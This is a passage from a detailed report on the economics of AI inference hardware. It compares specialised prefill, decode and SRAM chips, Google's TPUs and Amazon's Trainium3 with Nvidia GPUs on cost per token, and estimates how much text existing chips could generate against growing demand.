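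Zhang and colleagues then simulated whole clusters that had to answer 70 requests per second with BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion weights. For programming requests, with long inputs and very short answers, 18 servers of prefill chips and 7 of decode chips handled the same load as 25 H100 servers. They cost 41% less, and their maximum power was 13% lower than that of the most economical GPU cluster. For conversations, the best mix was 8 prefill servers and 17 decode servers, which cost 19% less than a cluster of H100s and used 17% less power.

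An operator who buys one of these mixes can find that customers want the other, so Zhang and colleagues also tested switching between them. After some prefill chips had switched to decode, the programming cluster handled 55 conversation requests per second. It was still 23% cheaper than H100s with the same output, though it drew 7% more power. The opposite change left a cost advantage of 11%. Switching was possible because the designers had deliberately left each chip reasonably good at the other phase. If the chips could do only one phase, the programming cluster's 7 decode servers would have limited it to about 29 conversation requests per second.

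With newer models, the savings were 22 to 43%, but these results don't transfer directly to the agents of 2026. The median programming input in the simulation was 1,500 tokens, and the prefill chip became slower than an H100 above about 12,000 tokens. Coding agents now send far longer inputs, though most of the tokens come from a cache. Zhang and colleagues also counted only the cost of manufacturing the processor and memory, not packaging or design. A data-centre GPU sells for many times that manufacturing cost, so a buyer would see savings of this size only if the manufacturer passed them on.

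### Nvidia's two attempts

Nvidia announced its own prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, it had 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 memory with a bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second, and could perform 20 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. It therefore had 60% of the ordinary Rubin's arithmetic speed and about a tenth of its memory bandwidth, which is very close to what Zhang and colleagues proposed.

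Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted that the CPX, a chip for reading prompts, was missing from Nvidia's plans in March 2026, and that the Groq 3, a chip for writing responses, had apparently taken its place. Later in the year, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said that Nvidia had restarted the CPX project and would begin production in early 2027, according to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*. Kuo based this on his industry research, not on an Nvidia announcement.

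According to Kuo, the new version is much less specialised. It uses HBM instead of GDDR7, with 168 gigabytes per chip, 42% less than an ordinary Rubin. It can do nearly as much arithmetic as an ordinary Rubin and has the same maximum power of 2,300 watts, but its connections to other chips are slower. Kuo says that eight of the new chips would have enough memory for most long inputs and their caches, which suggests that long contexts made the original design less attractive. Customers could buy between 64 and 256 of these chips and would use one for every ordinary Rubin. Kuo also says that processing inputs now makes up more than half of the work in inference.

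The Groq 3 has come further. Nvidia announced on 24 August 2026 that it was in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud to adopt it. Nvidia does not intend the chip to replace GPUs and describes three ways of combining the two:

- The GPUs do the prefill and send the KV cache to the Groq chips, which do all of the decode. The Groq racks then have to hold the weights and the caches.
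- The two take turns within every layer. The GPUs hold the caches and calculate attention, and the Groq chips run the experts.
- The Groq chips run only the small draft model in speculative decoding, and the GPUs check its proposals.

The second method takes the caches out of SRAM, which removes the limit of 43 users. Most of the model still has to fit there, however, because experts often account for more than 90% of a mixture-of-experts model's weights. A 500-gigabyte model would still need about 900 Groq chips, and every token would travel between the racks many times. The third method needs by far the fewest chips. A draft model with 8 billion 8-bit weights fits on 16, so one Groq rack could support several large GPU systems.

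Nvidia projects that Rubin and Groq racks together will deliver up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. The projection is for a model with 2 trillion weights that generates 400 tokens per second for each user. At 4 bits each, the weights would fill about eight Groq racks. Part of the gain comes from comparing Rubin with an older GPU, and part from the chosen speed, at which a GB200 has lost most of its throughput. Nvidia's revenue projections are a better guide to what the Groq chips add. Rubin alone would bring in up to five times the GB200's revenue per megawatt, and Rubin with Groq up to ten times, so the Groq chips account for a factor of two.

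Nvidia recommends ordinary GPUs for batch jobs and other work where total throughput matters more than speed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said he would give Groq chips about a quarter of the data-centre space intended for programming, according to 凤凰网. The Groq 3 could also add to the world's supply of AI chips in a way that more GPUs cannot, because it needs no HBM and Samsung makes it, while TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs.

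### Bringing more data close to the processor

Ma and Patterson argue that designers should improve memory and networks instead of adding more arithmetic. They propose four directions, none of which requires the whole model to fit into SRAM.

The first is high-bandwidth flash. Flash is the memory in phones and solid-state drives, and it keeps far more data in the same space than HBM does. By stacking flash dies in the way HBM makers stack theirs, manufacturers could match HBM's bandwidth with about ten times the capacity. Ma and Patterson give these approximate values for one stack or module:

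| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 | DDR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB | 64 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 0.05 TB/s |
| Delay before a read | Microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Power | Up to 80 W | 40 W | 12 W |

A single stack could hold all of Kimi K2.6. But reading the whole stack takes 313 milliseconds, so a model that needed all of its weights in every step would generate about three tokens per second. To reach 35 tokens per second, the chip can read at most 47 gigabytes per stack in each step, or 9% of the stack's contents. Flash is therefore useful for data that a chip needs to keep nearby but reads only occasionally.

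The weights of a mixture of experts fit this description when the model has only a few users, but not when it serves a large batch. Flash seems more suitable for Alibaba's problem with its hundreds of unpopular models. One chip could keep dozens of them ready, without having to load their weights from elsewhere when a request arrived. Ma and Patterson also suggest storing large collections that change slowly, such as a company's code or the documents behind a search engine.

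A processor with high-bandwidth flash would still need some HBM for the KV cache of ongoing conversations, because the cache changes with every token and flash cells wear out after a limited number of writes. SanDisk and SK Hynix have jointly defined a standard for this flash, and SK Hynix reports up to 2.69 times the throughput per watt for a GPU with both kinds of memory, according to *ThAME* (Dhingra, Pal and colleagues, 2026). When the two companies announced their cooperation in August 2025, SanDisk planned to deliver samples in the second half of 2026 and expected the first AI devices with the new memory in early 2027.

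Ma and Patterson's second direction is processing near memory, which puts small processors next to the memory so that data travels a shorter distance. They distinguish this from processing in memory, which puts the processors on the memory die itself. Processing in memory offers 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for processing near memory. But each processor in memory can reach only 32 to 64 megabytes, so programmers would have to cut a 500-gigabyte model into at least 7,800 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. With processing near memory, each piece can be 16 to 32 gigabytes, so 16 to 32 pieces are enough.

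Patel and Singh call processing in memory the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall, whereas Ma and Patterson found it too hard to program for large models in data centres. They may disagree partly over terminology, since many papers use "processing in memory" to cover near-memory processing as well. Samsung and SK Hynix have presented examples of processing in memory, and Marvell offers a near-memory product for ordinary DRAM. None of these has become a common way to serve large language models.

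The third direction is to stack memory directly on top of the processor. Today, HBM sits beside the processor and data must pass through the limited space along the edge of the die, whereas vertical connections can use the whole surface. The simpler version puts arithmetic circuits into the bottom layer of an existing HBM stack, which leaves the bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power by a factor of two or three. A custom stack could also raise the bandwidth, but it is difficult to cool. Designers could reduce the heat by running its processor slowly, which is acceptable for decode.

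ThAME shows how complex such a chip could become. Dhingra and colleagues assign the experts to stacks of an experimental memory that is as dense as flash and much faster to read. Attention runs on stacks of ordinary DRAM, which can be rewritten constantly, and a separate processor based on a Google TPU handles prefill. They report speeds up to 15.7 times those of competing designs, but ThAME and several of those competitors are research proposals.

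The fourth direction is to shorten delays between chips. Designers could connect chips so that messages pass through fewer intermediate points, let network switches add up partial results, and put small incoming messages straight into SRAM. Nvidia's switches can already combine results. The Groq 3's planned transfers serve the same purpose and are the furthest along of the ideas in this group. Ma and Patterson also suggest that when a message is late, a system could continue with an old or made-up value if the model's answers remain good enough.

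### Guessing what models will need

A new chip takes roughly two to three years to design and then stays in use for several more, so its designers have to guess how large future models will be, how those models will store earlier text and how much text users will send. Designers of general-purpose chips have to make the same guesses, but a wrong guess does more harm to a specialised chip because it lacks some of the general-purpose hardware.

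Groq and Cerebras initially bet wrongly on model size. Patel and Singh estimate that the number of weights in leading models grew more than a thousandfold in about five years. An SRAM system has to grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, which is why Groq's small chips now come in racks of 256.

The type of attention can change even faster. Patel and Singh calculate that a text of 128,000 tokens would need a KV cache of 68.7 gigabytes with Meta's Llama 2 7B. With Llama 3 8B, released nine months later, it needs 17.2 gigabytes, because several parts of the model share the same keys and values. DeepSeek's method saves even more memory. Such changes help chips with little memory, but longer contexts can offset these savings. An agent that sends 88,000 tokens to one model needs about as much cache memory as an agent that sends 22,000 tokens to a model whose cache is four times larger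 per token.

Patel and Singh point out that model developers made these changes to attention largely because memory bandwidth was scarce. This gives widely used chips an advantage, because if most developers have Nvidia GPUs or TPUs, they will design models that run well on them, which partly fulfils the manufacturer's guess about future models. A start-up with an unusual chip has to run whatever models developers produce. Mixtures of experts, for example, are difficult for a system like the Groq 3, which plans its transfers in advance, because which experts a token needs depends on the text. Nvidia's published measurements so far use Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts, and its results for very large models are projections.

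The greatest risk for decode chips is that models might stop generating one token at a time. Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, produce a whole block of output at once and improve it over several passes. Ma and Patterson note that this requires more arithmetic but not more memory bandwidth. If the method became common in language models, GPUs would have the right balance of arithmetic and bandwidth, and a chip with very fast memory and little arithmetic would be a poor choice.

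Operators can reduce the risk by specialising only part of their fleet. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a pool of ordinary GPUs beside the specialised chips and moving it between prefill and decode as demand changes. The ordinary GPUs would cost the operator more, but it could still use them if the next generation of models needs something different.

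## Do specialised chips serve capable models more cheaply?

In SemiAnalysis' tests in late 2026, chips from Google and Amazon served several large open models more cheaply than Nvidia GPUs of about the same age. These chips can also train models, so they are specialised for AI but not for inference alone. Public evidence on the cost of running models on inference-only chips is much scarcer.

### Comparing chips by more than arithmetic

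Decode depends mainly on memory, so a chip's peak operations per second are a poor guide to how many tokens it can generate. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an alternative for Epoch AI called the Inference Performance Index. It estimates a chip's capacity on a fixed set of agent workloads from its memory, its connections to other chips and its arithmetic speed. The unit is the capacity of one GB300. The following values are calculated from some of the results, as given in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

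| Chip | Peak 8-bit arithmetic (GB300 = 1) | Inference Performance Index (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, in a rack of 72 | 1 | 1 |
| B300, in a server of 8 | about 1 | 0.53 |
| H100 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

By arithmetic, a GB300 is worth 2.5 H100s. By the index, it is worth about 25.

Memory could account for much of the factor of 25. The GB300 has only 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 3.6 times its capacity, but these advantages reinforce each other. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, and a coding agent with 88,000 tokens of history needs about 3 gigabytes of KV cache. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, so after loading the weights they have room for about 45 agents, or 6 per chip. They need 24 milliseconds to read the weights and caches once. In the same time, a GB300 rack can read the weights and the caches of about 4,300 agents, or 60 per chip. Each GB300 therefore serves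 ten times as many agents at the same speed, mainly because the rack spends so little of its reading time on the weights. Slow connections between servers and the H100's lack of 4-bit arithmetic could account for much of the remaining difference.

The same calculation gives 42 agents per chip for a server with eight B300s. Memory thus explains a factor of 1.4 out of the 1.9 between the B300 and the GB300 in the index. The rest probably comes from the rack's faster network, which lets more chips share the experts.

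The index is based on a model of how chips behave, so it needs checking against measurements. Artificial Analysis replays the work of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports that its GB300 rack served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt in this test as the H100's generation. A GB300 uses more power than an H100, so the best result per chip was more than 20 times higher. Nvidia reported this figure itself and chose its best result, but the figure supports the index's order of magnitude. Neither comparison includes the price of the chips.

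### Higher speed and lower cost are different advantages

A chip can be attractive because it answers one user very quickly or because it produces tokens cheaply for many users. Chipmakers tend to advertise whichever result looks better. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, which contains its Rubin GPUs, illustrates the difference. NVIDIA (2026) claims that the rack leads MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. According to Nexithon Technologies, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second when handling 1,536 simultaneous requests, but each user received only 32 per second and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens per second, but total output fell to 804. If both runs used the same number of chips, serving each user five times as fast made each token about 61 times as expensive.

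SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro on different chips at a fixed speed of 200 tokens per second for each user, with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. A million tokens cost $1.41 on B300s, about $2.10 on a GB300 rack and $5.92 on a GB200 rack. AMD's MI355X could not reach this speed. None of the B200, B300, GB300 or MI355X could reach it with the long histories of coding agents.

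No GPU serves a large model at 1,000 tokens per second, so a customer who needs that speed cannot compare the price of Groq's or Cerebras' SRAM chips with a GPU's. This does not show what the SRAM chips cost at 50 tokens per second, where GPUs serve large batches. SemiAnalysis does not list either company's chips among the hardware it covers in InferenceX, so there is no open comparison of their costs with those of GPUs. The list does include OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño.

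### Google's TPU against Nvidia's GPUs

Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first independent InferenceX results for Google's Ironwood TPU in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, at 8 bits with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens (input and output together) cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300.

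Ironwood was cheaper here although it was slower. Their ratios imply an hourly cost of $1.21 for an Ironwood chip that an outside company buys, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. At these rates, the B200 must have produced about 17% more tokens than Ironwood, but it cost 43% more per hour. At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood produced 5% more tokens than either GPU, and therefore 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300.

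These costs apply to very large buyers who own their chips, and are far below the rents cloud customers paid in late 2026. They come from SemiAnalysis' own cost model, which it sells. The advantage also depends on how long users will wait. In the test with the largest advantage, the average wait for the first token was 5.4 seconds on Ironwood, 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. When Ibarra and colleagues compared systems by total response time, the B200 was cheaper at around 30 seconds.

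In September, Nvidia's strongest set-up, a GB300 rack with separate chips for prefill and decode, still delivered about 30% more per dollar than Google's Ironwood at medium response times. Google's public software could not yet separate the two phases efficiently, although Google had done this internally for years. Ibarra and colleagues expected the gap to close within a few months.

It closed in two, at least for Qwen3.5. In November, Shan and colleagues published results for AgentX, the benchmark based on recorded coding sessions. Three weeks later, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, added Amazon's Trainium3. The main comparisons are these:

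| Chip | Model | Compared with | Result per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | Qwen3.5, 8-bit | GB300 at 8 bits | Ironwood better at every speed |
| Ironwood | Qwen3.5, 8-bit | GB300 at 4 bits | About equal |
| Ironwood | GLM-5.2, 8-bit | B200, B300 and MI355X at 8 bits | Ironwood 1.2 to 2.7 times better |
| Ironwood | Kimi K3, 4-bit weights | GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X | Ironwood 1.15 to 2.5 times better |
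| Ironwood | Kimi K3, 4-bit weights | GB300 | Competitive |
| Trainium3 | GLM-5.2/5.3, 4-bit | GB300 at 4 bits | Trainium3 up to 2.28 times better |

On GLM-5.2, Nvidia's GPUs are still cheaper than Ironwood if they use 4-bit numbers, which loses some accuracy, so which chip is cheaper for this model depends on how much accuracy the customer will give up. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia's first attempt to regain the lead with 4-bit numbers was still 1.64 times worse per dollar across most of the range.

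### Why Trainium3 did so well

EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives hourly costs of $1.05 for a Trainium3 and $2.31 for a GB300, a ratio of 2.2. Multiplying that ratio by 1.04 gives almost exactly the reported advantage of 2.28. The headline's 4% is therefore probably Trainium3's lead in output per chip, and its lower hourly cost accounts for nearly all the rest of the advantage.

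That lead is still remarkable, because a Trainium3 has about half the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic, half its memory and 61% of its bandwidth. Per dollar, it has only about 10% more arithmetic and memory and 35% more bandwidth. It must have used its hardware much better to match the GB300's output. One reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that Trainium3 reached its full memory bandwidth in their tests even when it moved data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot do. Nvidia's software may also have been poorly tuned for this model and speed, in which case an update could remove part of Trainium3's advantage.

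At peak performance, one request in ten on Trainium3 waited at least 4.5 seconds for the first token, compared with 1.8 seconds on the GB300. But at every speed, Trainium3 was cheaper than every other chip in the test except Vera Rubin. That exception matters because Vera Rubin uses general-purpose GPUs. Amazon's chip was cheaper than the Nvidia generation that most customers had in 2026, but not clearly cheaper than the one Nvidia had just begun to deliver.

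### Where the savings come from

Google and Amazon save money with their own chips first of all because they don't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's high prices lower the average performance per dollar of all AI chips sold. Google does pay a partner, Broadcom, and makes some profit on sales to outsiders. But by Ibarra and colleagues' figures, an outside buyer's hourly cost is only about 17% above Google's own $1.03.

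Nvidia could respond by lowering its prices. If chips make up 60% of the hourly cost of a B200, Nvidia would have to cut their price by about 31% to match Ironwood at 100 tokens per second, and by 56% at 20 tokens per second. Google's cost advantage is therefore partly a matter of pricing and would disappear if Nvidia accepted lower profits, though customers would get cheaper tokens either way.

Designers can also save money by leaving out HBM, which works best for small models. Nexithon Technologies quotes Amazon's guidance for customers who rent Nvidia GPUs. Compared with the small L4, the L40S, which uses ordinary graphics memory, has about 2.5 times the throughput at 1.7 times the cost, and the H100 has 3.5 times the throughput at 3 times the cost. The L40S therefore has about 26% more throughput per dollar than the H100. The saving is much harder to achieve for a trillion-weight model,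 because it must be split across many chips with little memory, and these need a very good network between them.

Halving a chip's power draw would make a token only 3 or 4% cheaper. A chip that draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, uses 16 cents of electricity per hour at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is 7% of a GB300's hourly cost. But Quilici and colleagues describe electricity as a harder limit than money for the large labs. A lab with a fixed supply of electricity could run twice as many chips if each drew half as much power. It would produce more tokens in total as long as each chip produced more than half as many as a chip that draws full power.

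### What the largest customers buy

The leading developers have bought these chips in very large numbers. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest from Google. Anthropic also runs its Claude models on over a million Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. OpenAI uses Cerebras for some of its inference, and Meta has agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD chips.

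Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the average chip also improved, from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents. This measure counts only arithmetic, so if the new TPUs resemble the GB300, whose arithmetic and inference capacity differ tenfold, it could greatly understate their inference capacity.

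The contracts are limited evidence about cost. Anthropic ordered its TPUs mainly for training. It also took over Colossus 1 with its Nvidia GPUs, so it evidently bought what it could get. Having more than one supplier can also help a company negotiate better prices. Still, a lab would be unlikely to order a million TPUs and a million Trainium chips if it expected either to cost much more per token than Nvidia GPUs.

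### When a free chip is too expensive

In August, Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips produced up to five times as many tokens per dollar as AMD's when running GLM 5.3 with the serving engine SGLang at 150 tokens per second for each user. The gap was so large that serving the model on Nvidia's chips would have cost less even if AMD's chips had been free.

If chips are 60% of the total cost, an owner who gets them free still has to pay the other 40%. For a chip that produces a fifth of Nvidia's output per dollar, this would cut the cost of a token from five times Nvidia's to twice Nvidia's. Free chips would make tokens cheaper than Nvidia's only if chips made up more than 80% of the total cost.

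This result mostly reflects the state of SGLang on AMD hardware in August, rather than the quality of the hardware. When Quilici and colleagues ran the same model with AMD's own engine, ATOM, and measured speed over the whole request, AMD's chip was cheaper than a GB300 for part of the range. The result is also no evidence against specialisation, because AMD's chips are general-purpose GPUs like Nvidia's. But the arithmetic applies to specialised chips too. If power and space make up 40% of a GPU's total cost, a free chip that needs as much of both has to produce at least 40% as many tokens as the GPU to be worth installing. A start-up with excellent hardware and poor software can easily fall below that.

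A specialised chip also has to compete with the next GPU. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 runs Qwen3.5 with 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100, which is about three years older. That is a factor of 2.3 per year. If that pace continued, a chip five times as good per dollar as today's GPUs would lose its lead in about two years, roughly the time it takes to design one. The factor of 12 is for one model and includes the switch to 4-bit numbers on the newer chip, which Nvidia cannot repeat indefinitely. A designer should probably expect GPUs to improve more slowly than this, but still fast enough to matter.

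### Spreading the design cost

A chip maker has to recover the cost of design, test chips and software from the chips it sells or uses, so the cost per chip depends on how many it makes. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a design and each chip costs $6,000 to make. The design adds $5,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100,000 of them, but only $500 if it makes 1 million.

| Chips made | Design cost per chip | Total cost per chip |
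|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $56,000 |
| 40,000 | $12,500 | $18,500 |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 |
| 800,000 | $625 | $6,625 |

The company could instead buy GB200s, which cost about $37,000 each according to Epoch AI. If the new chip does as much work as a GB200, the company has to make about 16,000 to break even. If it does half as much, two of them must cost no more than one GB200, so the company has to make 40,000, and it also has to pay to house twice as many chips in its data centres.

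For Google, the design cost hardly matters. Even if it had spent ten times as much, $5 billion, the cost spread over a single quarter's shipments would be about $6,000 per chip. A start-up that sells 10,000 chips could not compete on price even if it manufactured them for free. It can survive by charging more for something GPUs don't offer, such as very high speed, or by finding a large customer early.

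### Software that starts from behind

New models usually run on Nvidia's GPUs on the day of their release, because the developers of vLLM and SGLang concentrate on those chips. AMD's chips get passable support. TPUs did not yet have comparable support in September 2026, when Google was still testing its new software for outside customers privately and had tuned it for only one model.

Much of the tuning has to be repeated for each kind of chip. For example, Google's engineers combined two small messages that chips exchanged in every layer of a mixture-of-experts model, which saved 80 microseconds per layer. Across the 58 such layers in DeepSeek-V3, this saved 4.6 milliseconds per pass, a large part of a decode step that typically takes about 20 milliseconds. The same change might save more on a GPU, or nothing, because the network is different.

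The set-up around a chip can matter more than the choice of chip. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with 512 agent sessions on one server with eight B300s, testing each configuration for eight hours. Nexithon Technologies reports that the server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour when KV caches were stored on solid-state drives as well as in HBM. The share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells such storage, and the baseline used only HBM, although many operators already keep KV caches in ordinary memory too. Even so, the gain in output is larger than any of the advantages of Ironwood or Trainium3 over Nvidia's chips.

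Updates also change costs quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that after an early-October result, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became 56% cheaper on a B300 and 40% cheaper on AMD's MI355X.

Model developers' choices can also favour one chip. Meta designed its Muse Spark model with GPUs in mind, and Shan and colleagues describe the TPU's cost for that model as competitive but not the best. Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which became common during its development or soon after. Google's next inference chip, the TPU 8i, has them.

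### Cheaper tokens from the same scarce parts

A lower cost per token doesn't necessarily mean the world can produce more tokens. Google's and Amazon's chips compete with Nvidia's for HBM and for TSMC's wafers and packaging capacity. If HBM limits how many chips can be made, the useful comparison is output per gigabyte of HBM.

Ironwood has no advantage over the B200 in output per gigabyte of HBM. At 20 tokens per second per user, both chips produced 49 tokens per second per gigabyte, with 192 GB on Ironwood and 180 GB on the B200. The B300 produced only about 33, because these fairly short requests could not fully use its extra memory. Replacing B200s with Ironwood chips would therefore save money but would not yield more tokens from a fixed supply of HBM. On GLM, Trainium3 matched the GB300's output with half the memory, so the same HBM would yield about twice as many tokens at that speed.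 It is uncertain whether this holds for other models.

### Which chips suit which work

The public results favour Google's and Amazon's chips for a company that runs a few large models all day at ordinary speeds and has engineers to tune the software. The saving is largest for Google and Amazon themselves and for customers like Anthropic that buy chips by the hundred thousand. These chips also suit agents that work unattended, because it doesn't matter if the first token takes four seconds instead of two.

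Nvidia's GPUs are the better choice for companies that change models often, want to use new models right away or accept the accuracy of 4-bit inference to save money. They also had the shortest waits for the first token in these tests, which matters for chat. Vera Rubin may be cheaper than Trainium3 even for steady agent work, if a buyer can get it. AMD's chips can be cheaper than both Nvidia's racks and its servers for particular models and response times, but only with the right inference engine.

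A cheap GPU without HBM may serve a small model at lower cost than any of these chips. SRAM chips are best for customers who will pay extra for very fast answers, such as a programmer who would otherwise be waiting for an agent. If the programmer costs $100 an hour and saves six minutes a day, the faster service is worth up to $10 a day, even if its chips produce tokens inefficiently.

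## How much more AI could the existing chips run?

The chips that companies have already bought limit how much AI can run today. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much text the newest of these chips could generate if they did nothing else. It counted the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72 and generated 1,000 tokens per request. The last column of the table adds the input that the chips would have to process.

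| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

This would give every person on Earth between 150,000 and 7 million output tokens a month. Longer inputs cut the output by a factor of 40, but cut the total text, input plus output, by less than a factor of three.

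### What the estimate assumes

The number of tokens the existing chips could generate depends heavily on the model. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2.6 scored 152, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 and 8 points below GPT-5.5 from April 2026. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price is gross profit and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token takes about 3.75 times as much computing as a Kimi K2.6 token, and the same chips could generate only 0.13 billion to 5.3 billion GPT-5.5 tokens per second.

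Epoch AI also assumes the model can use every chip, including those that are training other models or haven't been installed yet. Its estimate of throughput per rack, even after corrections for real hardware, is about four times what SemiAnalysis' benchmark suggests operators get.

However, the figure for long inputs is probably too low, because Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange in which the rack has to process all 128,000 tokens from the beginning. Coding agents mostly send text that the provider has already processed, and Quilici and colleagues found cache hit rates above 90% in their tests.

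Epoch AI's corrections give a rough idea of the difference. At 35 tokens per second for each user, a decode step can last 28.6 milliseconds. Fixed overhead takes 5 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 2.9, which leaves 20.7 for reading the KV caches. One user's cache is about 4.5 gigabytes and takes 0.026 milliseconds to read, so a rack can serve about 800 users. All 48,000 racks could then generate about 1.3 billion tokens per second instead of 0.5 billion, provided the arithmetic units can process the new input at the same time.

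### How much text people want

Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated about 5 billion for all providers. Both figures probably include input, so they should be compared with the last column of the table, where 5 billion is only 3 to 8% of capacity. Epoch AI compares the 5 billion with the output figures instead, so it is confident of enough capacity only for the two shorter kinds of request.

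Two of the corrections above could remove this apparently huge surplus. If racks deliver a quarter of Epoch AI's throughput figure, the same traffic takes 11 to 31% of capacity. If every token also took as much computing as one from GPT-5.5, the traffic would take 42 to 115%. The true share is probably lower because much of the traffic uses smaller models, such as those behind Google's search summaries, but nobody outside the large companies knows the mix of models.

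Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers, who use AI more intensively than most people. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day if each output token came with 25 input tokens. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are around 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers matched Meta's average or Apple's limit, they would need between 0.2 billion and 4 billion output tokens per second.

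The upper figure is calculated by using a spending limit as the average, so it is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. It also depends on input length. With 128 input tokens per output token and the same share of them cached, $300 buys only about 6.7 million output tokens. Demand at Apple's limit then falls to 1.1 billion tokens per second, between Epoch AI's supply figure of 0.5 billion and the 1.3 billion that cached input would allow.

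Demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold per year, while Google's and Exponential View's token counts have both grown about 10-fold per year. At these rates, a fleet using a tenth of its capacity would be full in just over two years. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is near or already here, especially for agents with long inputs.

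Token counts overstate how fast demand for computing grows. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and humans for 1.4 trillion, and that the agents were mostly rereading earlier text. If total tokens grew 10-fold while the share read from cache rose from 50% to 90%, the number of tokens that chips have to process from scratch would only double. The longer caches still take up memory and bandwidth, so demand for bandwidth grows faster than demand for arithmetic.

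### Why capacity for agents outgrew arithmetic

Supply may also have grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in May. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) used the Inference Performance Index to measure how many agents all the chips sold so far could serve. That number grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' total capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

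Inference capacity grew faster than arithmetic largely because newer chips replaced H100s as the typical chip. By the index, an H100 has only about a tenth as much inference capacity per unit of arithmetic as a GB300 in a rack. A hypothetical stock of chips can reproduce Li's result. Suppose it starts with 100 units of arithmetic, 38 in GB300 racks and 62 in H100s, so its inference capacity is 38 + 6.2 = 44.2. Over the next year, buyers add 160 units, all in GB300 racks. Arithmetic grows 2.6-fold to 260, and inference capacity grows 4.6-fold to 204.

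If arithmetic capacity grows 2.6-fold again with the same kind of chip, inference capacity will grow only 3-fold, because H100s no longer lower the average much. Another year of 4.6-fold growth would require either chips that improve on the GB300 as much as the GB300 improved on older chips, or a faster increase in sales.

Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, but that average includes an exceptional surge in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Total capacity cannot grow at a faster rate than the additions to it for long, so 3.4-fold growth may be too optimistic for the coming years.

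### Who uses the rest of the chips

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000, out of 12 to 16 million worldwide. These figures are uncertain because developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI often has to infer them from electricity use and spending (*AI Chip Users*, 2026).

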